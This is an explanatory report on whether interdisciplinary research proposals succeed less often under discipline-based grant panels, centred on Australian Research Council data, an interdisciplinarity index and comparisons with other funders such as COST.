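# Interdisciplinary research proposals and their success under discipline-based review panels

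## How grant panels work and what counts as interdisciplinary research

Government agencies and foundations pay for much academic research through competitive grants. A researcher writes a proposal, and the funder asks other researchers to judge it and funds the proposals they rate highest. Interdisciplinary research combines concepts, methods or data from two or more disciplines in one project, and many funders say they want more of it. Most of these funders still send proposals to disciplinary panels, which are groups of reviewers from one field or several closely related fields who compare and rank proposals together.

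Researchers who work across fields have long complained that discipline-based panels cost them funding. In Britain the complaint dates back at least to a 1990 report to the Advisory Board for the Research Councils, which raised the concern that peer review disadvantages interdisciplinary work. Lyall and King (2013) cited that report in *International good practice in the peer review of interdisciplinary research*, a study of more than 20 funders' review guidelines, and found that the concern persisted.

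### From submission to decision

Procedures differ between funders, but *Review of peer review* (2023), a study commissioned by UKRI, the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, describes a process that roughly matches practice in most of the world. Staff check that each application is eligible, two or three outside experts write reviews, a panel ranks the applications, and the agency's leadership approves the result.

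Suppose a marine ecologist and an economist want to study how fishing quotas change a coastal ecosystem. They pick a funding program, and usually a field within it. Agency staff then look for external reviewers, experts outside the agency who assess the proposal in writing. NERC, Britain's environmental research council, approaches members of its own standing college of reviewers and, where it needs other expertise, looks for other reviewers in Britain and abroad, according to its *What happens after you submit your application*. The applicants may answer the reviewers' comments before the panel meets.

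Few people on the panel will know the proposal well. *After submission*, a University of Leeds guide for applicants, describes a meeting at which usually two members introduce each application, summarise the reviews and say whether the applicants have dealt with the criticisms. Those two may not be specialists in the subject. At Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), panel members suggest grades beforehand, then agree final grades and rank the applications at the meeting. The ranked list becomes the funding recommendation. Members work from the reviews and the applicants' response and do not reassess the application themselves. The choice of external reviewers therefore matters a lot, because the panel has little basis for correcting a review that missed the point.

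The panel ranks proposals, but how many are funded depends on the budget and the size of the grants, as the University of Leeds points out. The resulting cut-off, called the funding threshold, is the score or rank below which proposals get nothing. An agency's success rate is its awards divided by its eligible applications. When the rate is low, many good proposals are close to the threshold, and one lukewarm review can put any of them below it.

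Small procedural rules also affect which proposals reach the panel. Under the Research Council of Finland's *Review routes*, every eligible application gets at least two individual reviews, and it goes to the panel if at least one reviewer gives it an overall rating of 5 or 6. If the ecologist gives the quota study a 5 and the economist rates it lower, the study still reaches the panel, but it might not under a rule that averaged the two scores.

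### Why panels follow disciplines

Large funders receive so many applications that they have to sort them somehow. UKRI assessed 28,866 applications for competitive grants in 2023–24 (National Audit Office, *UK Research and Innovation*, 2025). Sorting by discipline also makes proposals easier to compare. Ecologists broadly agree on what makes an ecological question worth asking and a method adequate, so they can rank ten ecology proposals with less argument than five from ecology and five from economics. In *A Short Guide to Evaluating Interdisciplinary Research* (2011), Lyall, Tait and colleagues accept that disciplines have coherent, agreed criteria of this kind, but dispute some reviewers' conclusion that work within one discipline must be more rigorous.

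Agencies also use disciplines to find reviewers and form panels. *Peer Review of Team Science Research*, a paper for the US National Academies, says the seemingly obvious way to define peers is by academic discipline. STFC, Britain's funder for particle physics and astronomy, chooses panel members who together cover the panel's scientific remit, according to its *Peer reviews*.

Funders often divide their budgets by panel too. An annex to the reviewers' guide of the European Research Council (ERC) lists panels with their indicative budgets. Where each panel has its own budget, funding a project that lies half outside the panel's field leaves less for projects wholly inside it. Officially, none of this should affect the outcome. According to the ERC's *Guide for peer reviewers* for its Synergy grants, the main aim of review is to select the best science, regardless of its discipline or how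 the panels are arranged.

The quota study has no obvious home in such a system, and somebody has to choose one. Lyall and King found funders making the choice in quite different ways:

- The ERC kept each proposal in a single panel, mainly the one the applicant named first, and let that panel ask members of other panels or outside referees for extra reviews.
- The Flemish research foundation, FWO, had four or five panel members read an interdisciplinary proposal in depth, where a proposal from one discipline got two or three.
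- The US National Science Foundation (NSF) often used co-review, in which two or more programs consider a proposal jointly.
- The Swiss National Science Foundation sent every project that its applicants declared interdisciplinary to a special committee, with two or three members from its regular divisions and six from outside.

Flanders also has a dedicated panel. FWO's *Specific Interdisciplinary Panel* lists a chair and eleven members for 2026. The panel accepts only proposals whose disciplines are sufficiently distinct, are each essential to the result, and together advance all the fields involved or a shared area. The last condition is demanding, because many useful projects borrow a routine method from one field to solve a problem in another and advance only the second.

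Agencies must also decide how long a panel should last. A standing panel keeps most of its members from year to year, which makes its judgements more consistent and gives members time to learn each other's vocabulary, though narrow views can become entrenched. An agency can instead assemble a new panel to suit each round's applications, which sounds better for unusual combinations of fields. UKRI found no empirical evidence on how these panels perform, only assumptions in the literature that they are beneficial.

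### Kinds and degrees of interdisciplinarity

People use "interdisciplinary" loosely, but the differences between it and related terms matter for review. In a multidisciplinary project, several disciplines study the same subject separately. For example, an ecologist counts fish, an economist values the catch, and each writes a separate report. An interdisciplinary project in the strict sense integrates this work, perhaps in one model where fishing fleets and the fish stock affect each other. A transdisciplinary project also includes people from outside academia as partners, so fishers and regulators help frame the questions and interpret the answers.

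Huutoniemi and Ràfols (2016), in *Interdisciplinarity in research evaluation*, connect these categories with three different benefits, but warn that real projects mix them. Multidisciplinary work offers breadth, and reviewers can judge it by combining the standards of the disciplines involved. Interdisciplinary work offers integration, which needs its own standards. Transdisciplinary work may change how the disciplines divide up the subject, and there are no settled standards for judging that. A disciplinary panel could therefore handle the side-by-side quota study fairly well by adding an economist, but it is much less clear whom to add for the other two versions.

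Most statistical studies of funding cannot tell these kinds apart. They measure diversity, which has three components. Rafols and Meyer (2009), in *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity*, define variety as the number of categories a piece of research draws on, balance as how evenly it draws on them, and disparity as how different the categories are from each other. Let $p_i$ be the share of a project that belongs to field $i$, and $d_{ij}$ the distance between fields $i$ and $j$. A common index, Simpson diversity, covers variety and balance:

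$$1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

The Stirling index weights each pair of fields by the distance between them, so that disparity counts too:

$$\Delta=\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Rafols and Meyer give two distances that show how much this matters. Nanoscience lies only 0.0354 from materials science, and applied physics lies 0.1916 from it. Three invented projects then score as follows:

| Fields | Split | Simpson | Stirling |
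|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoscience, materials science | 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| Applied physics, materials science | 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.096 |
| Applied physics, materials science | 90/10 | 0.18 | 0.034 |

The top two projects are equally diverse on the Simpson index. On the Stirling index, the one with applied physics is about five times as diverse as the other, and even the 90/10 project scores higher than the equal split between closely related fields.

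Neither index measures whether the project joins its fields together. Rafols and Meyer propose a separate property for that, coherence, which is how closely the pieces of knowledge in a project are already linked. An article that cites several disciplines may be making a new connection if their literatures have little to do with each other, but if its sources are closely linked, it probably belongs to an established specialty that straddles the official boundaries. The difference matters for grants because an established specialty has its own experts for an agency to call on. Lyall and colleagues describe the shortage of qualified referees as particularly acute for novel combinations.

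### Finding the interdisciplinary proposals

To compare success rates, one must first decide which proposals are interdisciplinary. The simplest method is to rely on what applicants declare, by ticking a box or naming a second panel on the form. But applicants have reasons to misreport. Lyall and King note that some researchers take up interdisciplinary work because they think it attracts money, while others may hide it for fear of a hostile panel.

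Field codes are harder to manipulate, though not impossible. In Australia, applicants choose Field of Research codes from an official classification and give each a percentage weight, and diversity formulas can use these weights as the share of each field. The result still depends on how finely the classification divides research. Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, point out that the same work can look more interdisciplinary under a scheme with 250 categories than under one with 40.

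Analysts can also use text or citations instead of relying on what applicants declare. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) uses text to measure the novelty of NSF education research proposals, based on how far their content lies from that of earlier funded proposals in the same division. The paper sensibly treats novelty separately from topical diversity, since a proposal can be new within one field. Citation measures mostly come from studies of published articles. Because a rejected proposal may never produce an article, this is a serious limitation for studying who gets rejected.

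The methods sometimes give very different results. Wang and Schneider applied 16 measures to 224 subject categories, using the references in articles from 2010. Nanoscience, which most people would call interdisciplinary, ranked 3rd on a measure of how widely a field spreads its references and 209th on one that counts citation links between distant fields. Mathematics ranked 221st when they scored each article separately and averaged the scores, but 79th when they pooled all the field's references and scored the pool. Those two versions of the index correlate at 0.91 across all the categories, so measures that correlate strongly overall can still rank a particular field very differently.

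Grant data are no better for identifying interdisciplinary research. In *Interdisciplinary Research*, Adams, Loach and Szomszor (2016) compared indicators drawn from grant applications, the text of papers, the works those papers cited and the authors' departments, and got seriously inconsistent results. Ian Viney, director of evaluation at the Medical Research Council, which funded the work, had expected some indicators to do better than others. But in RCUK's accompanying statement, *Interdisciplinary Research* (2016), he called it a surprise that some gave "entirely conflicting results". If one study finds a funding gap and another finds none, they may have counted different proposals as interdisciplinary.

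### The paradox of interdisciplinarity

In 2000, the sociologist Peter Weingart used the phrase "paradox of interdisciplinarity" to describe how praise for crossing disciplines kept growing while research split into ever narrower specialties. Woelert and Millar (2013), in *The 'paradox of interdisciplinarity' in Australian research governance*, applied the phrase to research funding, where policy encourages interdisciplinary work but the systems that distribute money and credit reward it poorly.

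Woelert and Millar base their argument on government documents. Reports from the late 1990s onward present interdisciplinary research as a source of innovation and as necessary for solving big problems. Meanwhile, the official research classification grew from 584 codes in 1993 to 1,417 in 2008. Its main advice for work that fitted no single code was "disaggregation", which meant splitting the work into disciplinary pieces and coding each one. Woelert and Millar argue that this raises the risk of poor review, because the agency may then pick an expert for each piece and nobody who understands the whole. Their argument is plausible, but they had no success rates to test it.

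The mismatch is not unique to Australia. For *Interdisciplinarity*, Gleed and Marchant (2016) interviewed funding agencies for the Global Research Council, an international association of funders. Most agencies had informal practices but no formal policy for supporting interdisciplinary research, and many said it was still difficult to review even after they had adapted their procedures.

### Four explanations for a lower success rate

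An analysis of Australian Research Council applications found that interdisciplinary proposals won funding less often. Bammer (2016), in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, discussed possible reasons, drawing on earlier research into whether doctors could prescribe heroin to dependent users. The police worried about a "honeypot effect", in which a trial would attract users from elsewhere. That question was not on the agenda of any discipline involved, so a reviewer from one of them might have thought it irrelevant. Such a reviewer would also struggle to judge the plan for combining the parts of the research. Poorly matched reviewers are therefore one possible cause of the gap, and if they are the main one, better matching should narrow it.

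A reviewer can understand a project and still mark it down. The heroin study needed an estimate of the number of users, which was essential to the project but may have looked pedestrian to a demographer. Only the economists did work that advanced their own field. Lyall and colleagues report a similar case from a British panel on which one of them was the only interdisciplinary expert. She recommended funding a proposal. Each disciplinary expert found it competent in their own area but advised rejection because it did not advance that area, and the majority won. Adding more disciplinary experts would only have made the vote more lopsided. This is one anecdote, told by the person who was outvoted, but it illustrates the problem of conflicting standards.

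The panels may also be right that interdisciplinary proposals are weaker on average. Bammer takes this possibility seriously and partly blames interdisciplinary researchers for never having explained what separates their best work from their worst. There are other reasons to expect some weakness. Applicants may add a second discipline just to suit a call for proposals, and Gleed and Marchant cite an estimate that interdisciplinary projects need at least two years to get going, which leaves at most one year of a standard three-year grant. Panel scores cannot show whether the proposals are weaker, because the fairness of those scores is in dispute, so another measure of quality is needed, such as what projects go on to produce.

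The remaining explanation is that interdisciplinary proposals go more often to fields with low success rates, which would produce a gap even if they were as good as other proposals and treated the same. For example, if one field funds 30% of its applications and another funds 10%, and disciplinary proposals divide equally between the two, 20% of them succeed. If four in five interdisciplinary proposals go to the second field, and each field funds them at its usual rate, only 14% succeed. Comparing proposals within the same field removes this effect, and Bammer notes that the Australian gap remained after the analysts allowed for each proposal's primary field.

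## The Australian Research Council data

Bammer's explanations concern one analysis in particular, *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016). It uses records of all 18,476 proposals submitted from 2010 to 2014 to the Discovery Programme of the Australian Research Council, the country's largest government funder of basic research outside medicine. The records include rejected proposals, which are needed to calculate a success rate. Most earlier studies had used lists of funded projects or small samples.

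The Discovery Programme suits the question well because its one annual competition covers fundamental research in every discipline, including the arts. It drew about 3,500 proposals a year and funded 15% to 20% of them. Medical research and partnerships with industry mostly go to other schemes, so the results may not apply to them. For each proposal, Bromham and colleagues knew the field codes, the number of investigators, the type of university and whether the council's assessors had recommended funding, but not the applicants' names.

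The Australian Research Council relied on its College of Experts, a body of researchers. Its *Appendix 5* lists the members by discipline, with three-year terms starting between 2012 and 2015. One group covered engineering, mathematics and informatics, so a proposal that joined computing to statistics could stay within one group, but one that joined computing to philosophy could not. The council kept this kind of structure for Discovery Projects 2022, using 80 College members on five discipline panels and 9,402 reports from independent assessors, according to its *Selection Report* for that round.

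### Measuring the distance between fields

Every applicant had to choose at least one of 1,238 Field of Research codes and give each code they chose a percentage weight. (Woelert and Millar's figure of 1,417 also counts the broader categories above these.) The codes form a tree. Division 06 (Biological Sciences) contains nine groups. One of them, 0603 (Evolutionary Biology), contains 12 fields, including 060309 (Phylogeny and Comparative Analysis). Two codes are closely related if they share a group and distantly related if they belong to different divisions.

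Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare lakes, because a lake with five closely related fish species is less diverse than one with five unrelated species. *Phylogenetic Measures of Biodiversity* (Helmus, Bland and colleagues, 2007) introduced a measure for this called phylogenetic species evenness, which reaches its maximum of 1 when all the species are equally common and none are related. Bromham and colleagues, who are biologists, treated each proposal as a lake, its codes as the species and the percentage weights as the numbers of fish. They called the result interdisciplinary distance, or IDD.

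Suppose a lake has $n$ species, with $m_i$ fish of species $i$ and $m$ fish in total. Let $\bar m$ be the average number of fish per species and $\mathbf{M}$ the column of the $m_i$. The matrix $\mathbf{C}$ holds the similarities: $c_{ij}$ is the length of tree that species $i$ and $j$ share, starting from the root. Helmus and colleagues define the measure as

$$\text{PSE}=\frac{m\,\text{diag}(\mathbf{C})'\mathbf{M}-\mathbf{M}'\mathbf{C}\mathbf{M}}{m^2-\bar m\,m}$$

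For grant proposals this becomes much simpler. All the codes sit at the bottom level of the classification, so each is equally far from the root, and that distance can be set to 1. Then $\text{diag}(\mathbf{C})'\mathbf{M}$ is just $m$, and the numerator is $m^2-\sum_{i,j} m_i m_j c_{ij}$. The average $\bar m$ equals $m/n$, which makes the denominator $m^2(1-1/n)$. Dividing top and bottom by $m^2$, and writing $p_i=m_i/m$ for the weight of code $i$, gives

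$$\text{IDD}=\frac{n}{n-1}\Big(1-\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,c_{ij}\Big)$$

The sum includes the terms where $i=j$, for which $c_{ii}=1$. Since the weights add up to 1, the bracket equals $\sum_{i,j} p_i p_j(1-c_{ij})$. This is the Stirling index from the previous section, with $1-c_{ij}$ as the distance between two fields. IDD is therefore the Stirling index multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, which lets a proposal reach an IDD of 1 however many codes it has.

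Take a project that is 50% machine learning, 25% philosophy and 25% economics. The three codes belong to separate divisions, so assume they share no branch and every $c_{ij}$ between them is zero. The squared weights add up to $0.25+0.0625+0.0625=0.375$, and

$$\text{IDD}=\frac{3}{2}\,(1-0.375)=0.9375$$

or about 0.94. Other splits between unrelated fields give quite different scores:

| Weights | IDD |
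|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 0.36 |
| 50/45/5 | 0.82 |
| 50/25/25 | 0.94 |
| 50/50 | 1.00 |

The order of the last three rows is a little strange. A project split evenly between computing and philosophy scores 1.00. Moving 5 percentage points from philosophy to economics lowers the score to 0.82, even though the project then uses one more field. IDD increases with balance and disparity, but the factor $n/(n-1)$ removes most of the effect of variety. Bromham and colleagues included the number of codes separately in their model and also tried measures of variety and balance alone. They concluded that both balance and disparity affect the chance of funding.

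The scores also depend on branch lengths. In biology these can come from genetic data, but research fields have no such data. Helmus and colleagues allow arbitrary lengths between taxonomic levels where better data are missing, and an official classification of research needs a similar choice. For two equally weighted codes, IDD is $1-c_{ij}$. If the three levels of the classification were equally far apart, two codes from one group would score 0.33, two from different groups in one division 0.67, and two from different divisions 1.

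Bromham and colleagues also clustered the divisions into broader domains. Adding that level to the tree would make some divisions partly related. If philosophy and economics shared a quarter of their branch, for example, the IDD of the machine learning project would fall from 0.94 to 0.89, which would hardly change its predicted success rate.

The formula divides by zero when a proposal has only one code, so Bromham and colleagues gave such proposals an IDD of 0. In *psd*, the documentation for software that calculates the measure, Helmus permits this convention but advises care with conclusions that depend on it. The convention puts every single-code proposal at the bottom of the scale, including any whose applicants left out a second field.

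### The size of the gap

The outcome is either yes or no, so Bromham and colleagues used a form of logistic regression, which models the log of the odds of success. Theirs was a mixed model, meaning that it can also absorb differences between groups of proposals, such as those from different years. If $P$ is the probability that assessors recommend a proposal, the fitted line is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=-1.35506-0.40268\times\text{IDD}$$

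Converting the log odds back into probabilities gives these success rates:

| IDD | Log odds | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.355 | 20.5% |
| 0.50 | −1.556 | 17.4% |
| 0.94 | −1.733 | 15.0% |
| 1 | −1.758 | 14.7% |

About 205 of every 1,000 single-code proposals would succeed, compared with about 147 of every 1,000 with the maximum IDD. The odds ratio for maximum-IDD proposals relative to single-code ones is $e^{-0.40268}$, or 0.67. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.059 for the slope, so the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.75. The P value is about $10^{-11}$, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

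The gap is large enough to matter to a researcher choosing between two projects, but IDD is a weak predictor of whether any one proposal will be funded, since four out of five single-code proposals also fail. The 15.0% for the machine learning project is an average for Australian proposals with that score, so it is only a rough guide for AI alignment proposals sent to a different funder.

The relationship between IDD and funding success remained negative after Bromham and colleagues allowed for the year, the number of codes and the primary field. Team size does not explain it either. Each additional chief investigator raised the log odds of funding by 0.03, so it would take about 13 more investigators to cancel the difference between an IDD of 0 and an IDD of 1. Larger teams also proposed only slightly more interdisciplinary work, with a rank correlation of 0.09.

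Differences between groups of universities explain little of the association between IDD and lower success. Universities are the formal applicants under the funding rules (Australian Research Council, 2014), and research-intensive ones win more often. If they also submitted narrower proposals, IDD would appear to reduce success even if it had no effect. But IDD hardly varied between groups of universities, and adjusting for group changed the slope only from −0.40 to −0.39.

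Bromham and colleagues also used a cruder measure, searching titles and summaries for words such as "interdisciplinary" and "cross-disciplinary". Proposals that used these words had higher IDD scores and lower success rates. The gap in success rates therefore does not come solely from how the index is calculated, although the word search was less able to detect it.

The paper had a warm reception. *Interdisciplinary Research Attracts Less Funding*, Williams's news story from the day of publication, quotes the systems biologist Luís Amaral, who called it the first study to confirm the suspicion rigorously. Williams describes Amaral and the ecologist Matthew Helmus as outsiders to the research, but both had peer-reviewed it for the journal, and Helmus was the lead author of the paper that introduced the measure. Their interest is a good sign but does not independently confirm the findings.

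### Results by field

Bromham and colleagues then fitted a model in which each of the 22 research divisions had its own success rate and slope for IDD. Nearly all the slopes were negative. The slope in the mathematical sciences was −0.68 (an odds ratio of about 0.51), steeper than the national figure. Adding IDD to the model improved its fit significantly ($\chi^2=57.94$ on 22 degrees of freedom, $P=4.5\times10^{-5}$). The test has one degree of freedom for each division's slope, so it shows that IDD matters in at least some divisions, but not that the slopes differ from one another.

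The division slopes help rule out averaging, the idea that a mixed proposal gets a success rate somewhere between those of its fields. If 30% of proposals succeed in one field and 10% in another, averaging would mean that combining the two lowers the success rate for researchers from the first field and raises it for those from the second. Averaging would therefore produce many positive and many negative slopes across all divisions. Bromham and colleagues found mostly negative slopes, in divisions with low success rates as well as high ones.

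Averaging across groups within a division could still distort the result. Biological Sciences, for example, contains nine groups, and the council may fund some of them more often than others. If the less successful groups also used more distant codes, the division would show a negative slope even if reviewers treated every proposal alike. Comparing proposals within each group would test this, but many groups would have few proposals.

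Several divisions have too few proposals for a precise estimate of the slope. The national slope has a standard error of 0.059 with 18,476 proposals, and a division with a fiftieth of the proposals would have a standard error about seven times as large. The Australian Research Council's *Interdisciplinary Data Report* (2019) gives the number of projects funded in each division, a rough guide to the divisions' relative sizes. The table below uses each division's share of funded projects to estimate how uncertain the slope would be in four divisions if each had the national value of −0.40. These uncertainties are approximated from sample size, not taken from slopes fitted to each division.

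| Division | Share of funded projects, 2019 | Approximate standard error | 95% interval around −0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and computing sciences | 6.5% | 0.23 | −0.86 to 0.05 |
| Economics | 2.4% | 0.38 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Law and legal studies | 1.9% | 0.43 | −1.25 to 0.44 |
| Philosophy and religious studies | 1.7% | 0.45 | −1.29 to 0.49 |

All four intervals include zero. For philosophy, the interval would run from a cut of almost three quarters in the odds of success to an increase of about 60%. Even if computing had exactly the national penalty, the penalty would be barely detectable in five years of the field's proposals. The national estimate is a better guide for each of these fields than a slope fitted to that field alone, unless there is a separate reason to think the field is unusual.

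The published error bars for the divisions are probably too wide. The model treats mathematics as the reference, so another division's slope is the mathematics slope plus a difference. To get the error for that slope, Bromham and colleagues squared the standard errors of those two numbers, added the squares and took the square root. This method is correct only for independent estimates. Here, when chance makes the mathematics slope too high, it makes the difference too low, so the errors partly cancel. A correct calculation would subtract this shared error. Some divisions may therefore have clearer penalties than the published figure suggests, although economics, law and philosophy would still have few proposals.

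### Bias or weaker proposals

The success rate could be lower because reviewers undervalued interdisciplinary work or because the work was worse. The records do not show whether all, some or none of the 58 missing awards per 1,000 proposals represent good projects that reviewers misjudged. They contain no reviewers' scores or reports, no information about the reviewers' expertise and no separate measure of quality.

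Bromham and colleagues take both possibilities seriously, for much the same reasons as Bammer. If reviewers mark interdisciplinary proposals down, even a small deduction would push some below the funding threshold. Bromham and colleagues add that interdisciplinary projects may produce fewer papers, or may produce outputs, such as shared data, that assessors don't count.

The data also lack the applicants' track records. In the 2025 Discovery Projects round, the investigators' capability accounted for 30% of the score. A researcher who has published in both philosophy and computing may have a thinner record in each field than a specialist does. If assessors marked that researcher down, people would disagree about whether this was a fair judgement of experience or bias against interdisciplinary careers. Controlling for the type of university doesn't adequately account for track records, because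 they vary enormously within a university.

The records also don't cover projects that nobody submitted. Researchers who expect hostile reviewers may submit only their strongest interdisciplinary ideas. The proposals that reach the council would then be better than average, and an equal success rate could hide some bias. If applicants instead stretched weak projects across several fields to please a funder, the gap in success rates would widen even without bias.

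The study establishes an association between interdisciplinarity and lower funding success in one large national competition, and the association remains after the obvious controls. Changing the review process would help only to the extent that the process causes the lower success.

### The council's response

The Australian Research Council responded to the result in October 2016, just over three months after the paper appeared, by issuing its *Statement of Support for Interdisciplinary Research*. In it, the council promised to analyse the proposals that applicants labelled as interdisciplinary, to identify College members and assessors with suitable expertise, and to publish data on these proposals in its selection reports.

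The following year Senator Kim Carr asked the council in writing what it had done about the study. In its answer, which appears in the Senate Education and Employment Committee's *Interdisciplinary projects* (2017), the council said that its proposal form now let applicants mark their work as interdisciplinary and that it was recruiting College members and assessors with interdisciplinary expertise. For 2017, the success rate across all its schemes was 18.5% for interdisciplinary proposals and 18.7% for all proposals.

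The second figure includes the interdisciplinary proposals, so it understates the gap. The council also told the Senate that 59% of funded projects had the box ticked, which is enough to work out the success rate for proposals without a tick. If 187 of 1,000 proposals succeeded, about 110 of the successful proposals would have had the box ticked. At a success rate of 18.5%, those 110 would have come from about 596 proposals. That leaves 77 awards among 404 unticked proposals, or 19.0%. The gap was therefore about half a percentage point.

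Most of the successful applicants tick the box for interdisciplinary research, but this is a very different measure from IDD and doesn't show that the penalty has disappeared. It puts a biologist who borrows a statistical method in the same category as a team of philosophers and engineers. In the 2019 data, 83% of the applicants who ticked the box cited their methodology as a reason and 65% cited the investigators, with more than one reason allowed. Those answers don't show how far apart the fields were.

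The share of funded projects with the box ticked also differs between fields. In 2019 it was 95% in medical and health sciences, 80% in philosophy, 68% in law, 46% in economics, 42% in computing and 32% in physics. Philosophers may do more interdisciplinary work than computer scientists, or they may use the word more freely. If fields where many people tick the box also have unusually high or low success rates, a simple comparison of ticked and unticked proposals mixes differences between fields with differences in how reviewers treat proposals.

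The 2017 figures also pool schemes that fund quite different things. The 2019 report separates them:

| Scheme | Success rate, box ticked | Success rate, box not ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery Projects | 21.5% (377 of 1,752) | 23.7% (277 of 1,169) |
| Early-career awards | 17.6% (129 of 735) | 16.6% (71 of 427) |
| Future Fellowships | 16.8% (73 of 435) | 17.5% (27 of 154) |
| Linkage Projects | 30.2% (89 of 295) | 33.3% (51 of 153) |
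| All nine schemes | 20.8% (730 of 3,505) | 22.2% (439 of 1,977) |

Discovery Projects is the most relevant scheme because it funds the same kind of general research project that the earlier data cover. Its gap was 2.2 percentage points, compared with half a point for all schemes in 2017. The Discovery Projects gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a disadvantage of 5.3 points to an advantage of 0.9. The Australian Research Council described the rates as generally on a par and warned against drawing direct conclusions from them.

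A gap of this size could occur even if nothing had changed since 2014. At 2019 success rates, the slope from the original study would produce a difference of 2.2 points if the ticked proposals scored, on average, about 0.3 higher on IDD than the unticked ones. That is plausible for two such loosely defined groups, but the council did not publish their IDD scores. The penalty may have persisted but been obscured by the tick-box, or better matching of assessors may equally have reduced it.

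Timing complicates the comparison further. The October 2016 statement lists the question on the form among the measures already in place, but describes the review of assessment procedures as work for 2016–17. The 2017 awards are therefore unlikely to reflect all of the changes. For these reasons, the later figures neither confirm nor refute the 2016 study. A proper test would apply the same IDD formula and controls to Discovery proposals from before and after the changes.

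### Two-stage review and the new schemes

Applicants for Discovery Projects must now first submit a short expression of interest, and only those shortlisted may send a full application. According to the Australian Research Council's *DPEI25 Selection Report for funding commencing in 2025*, three College members assessed each of the 4,147 expressions of interest. The council still ranked the proposals in five discipline panels, but it chose assessors from the whole College by expertise, regardless of panel. A proposal on machine learning and philosophy could therefore have a philosopher among its assessors while competing against engineering projects.

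With only three assessors, one poor match can badly damage a proposal's chances. As a safeguard, council staff also checked the median score when two assessors differed by more than two letter grades and the average score left the proposal off the shortlist. Another 46 proposals were shortlisted because their median was high enough. The rule helps a project that two assessors admire and one dismisses, but not a project with one admirer and two sceptics, which is a likely result when only one assessor understands how the parts fit together.

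At the second stage, 70 College members on five panels considered 1,132 full applications, with 3,260 reports from independent assessors. The Australian Research Council reported a success rate of 47.3%, which looks like a huge improvement on 16.3% the year before. It counts only the applicants who survived the shortlist. Dividing the awards by the original expressions of interest gives 12.9%:

| Panel | Expressions of interest | Shortlisted | Funded | Funded as share of expressions of interest |
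|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences and biotechnology | 1,088 | 298 | 136 | 12.5% |
| Engineering, information and computing | 1,119 | 281 | 128 | 11.4% |
| Humanities and creative arts | 386 | 137 | 70 | 18.1% |
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry and earth sciences | 768 | 201 | 106 | 13.8% |
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | 786 | 224 | 96 | 12.2% |
| Total | 4,147 | 1,141 | 536 | 12.9% |

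The primary field code determines a project's discipline in these figures. The difference between the computing and humanities panels, 6.7 percentage points, is larger than the whole fitted gap between an IDD of 0 and an IDD of 1. Anyone who compares success rates without allowing for the panel could easily mistake such differences for an effect of interdisciplinarity. A team of philosophers and computer scientists wouldn't necessarily gain by choosing philosophy as its primary field, since the humanities panel may receive stronger proposals or judge the technical parts harshly.

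Panels don't differ this much in every scheme. According to its *Selection Report* for the 2026 early-career awards, the Australian Research Council funded between 13.0% and 13.2% of applications in each of the five panels. Choosing a panel for its success rate therefore offers almost no advantage, and a proposal's chances depend on how it compares with others in the same panel.

The Australian Research Council's *Discovery Projects Expressions of Interest* (2025) shows that the 2026 round of Discovery Projects kept the three assessors and the five panels at the first stage. The council lists the selection reports for that round as "available soon". The reports for Discovery Projects 2025 and the 2026 early-career awards break down the results by discipline, university and gender, but not by interdisciplinarity, despite the council's undertaking in 2016. Its revised statement of 2024 keeps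 the question on the application form, but the council now promises only to analyse success rates "from time to time". There is therefore no recent official figure to compare with those of 2017 and 2019.

Larger changes will follow from the Australian Research Council's *National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report* (2026), published in July, which replaces 15 schemes with seven and commits the council to redesigning assessment for each. The reviewers heard in consultation that existing procedures might be too conservative for novel or risky research. They want to encourage interdisciplinary approaches, use more international assessors and consider trials of new review methods, including AI as a supplement to peer review. They do not specify how panels should handle a proposal that crosses disciplines.

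The two new schemes that matter most for interdisciplinary teams are Explore and Breakthrough. Explore will fund high-risk projects, with about 150 grants a round and 5% of the program's money. The Australian Research Council's *Revitalised NCGP* gives March 2027 as its expected opening date. Breakthrough will award about 700 grants a round, receive at least half of the money in most years, and is due to open in the third quarter of 2028, according to the council's *New NCGP Schemes*. A more adventurous panel for Explore would affect only a small part of the budget, so most interdisciplinary teams will probably depend on how the council reviews Breakthrough.

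Projects that join medicine to other fields face another boundary, because a separate agency, the National Health and Medical Research Council, funds medical research. In August 2026 the two agencies agreed to work together on assessment reform and invest in cross-disciplinary collaboration (Australian Research Council, *Towards a more trusted, collaborative and connected research system*, 2026). The Australian Research Council also plans regular evaluations of its new schemes. If it keeps asking applicants for weighted field codes, it could calculate IDD for every proposal, whether or not applicants call their work interdisciplinary, and repeat the 2016 analysis on each round.

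## Success rates at funders that review differently

If disciplinary panels cause the Australian gap, the gap should be smaller or absent at funders that rank proposals some other way. COST, a European programme for research networks, has no disciplinary panels and comes closest to a direct test. Britain and Canada made a smaller change, keeping panels but recruiting members specifically to judge interdisciplinary work.

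### COST: one pool and matched reviewers

COST (European Cooperation in Science and Technology) pays for researchers in different countries to form networks, but does not fund the research itself. Applicants list up to five research areas, which COST uses to find reviewers with matching expertise. All proposals compete in a single pool.

Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022), in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, analysed 1,928 proposals from five COST calls between March 2015 and September 2017, along with 5,330 evaluations by 3,050 reviewers. A proposal's degree of interdisciplinarity had a negligible and statistically insignificant effect on its score. This result held across scientific fields and for reviewers with different expertise. They also found no evidence of "turf wars", in which reviewers defend their own discipline's territory.

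Seeber reports in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone* that the team tested several measures of interdisciplinarity and controlled for other predictors of the score. Using several measures is a strength because they often give different results.

COST does use a review panel, but the panel is assembled for the call and does not belong to a discipline. According to BELSPO (2021), Belgium's science policy office, three experts first assess each proposal remotely and write a consensus report. The panel then checks the reports, settles remaining disagreements and ranks the proposals by their consensus marks, so it mostly works from marks that matched experts have already agreed.

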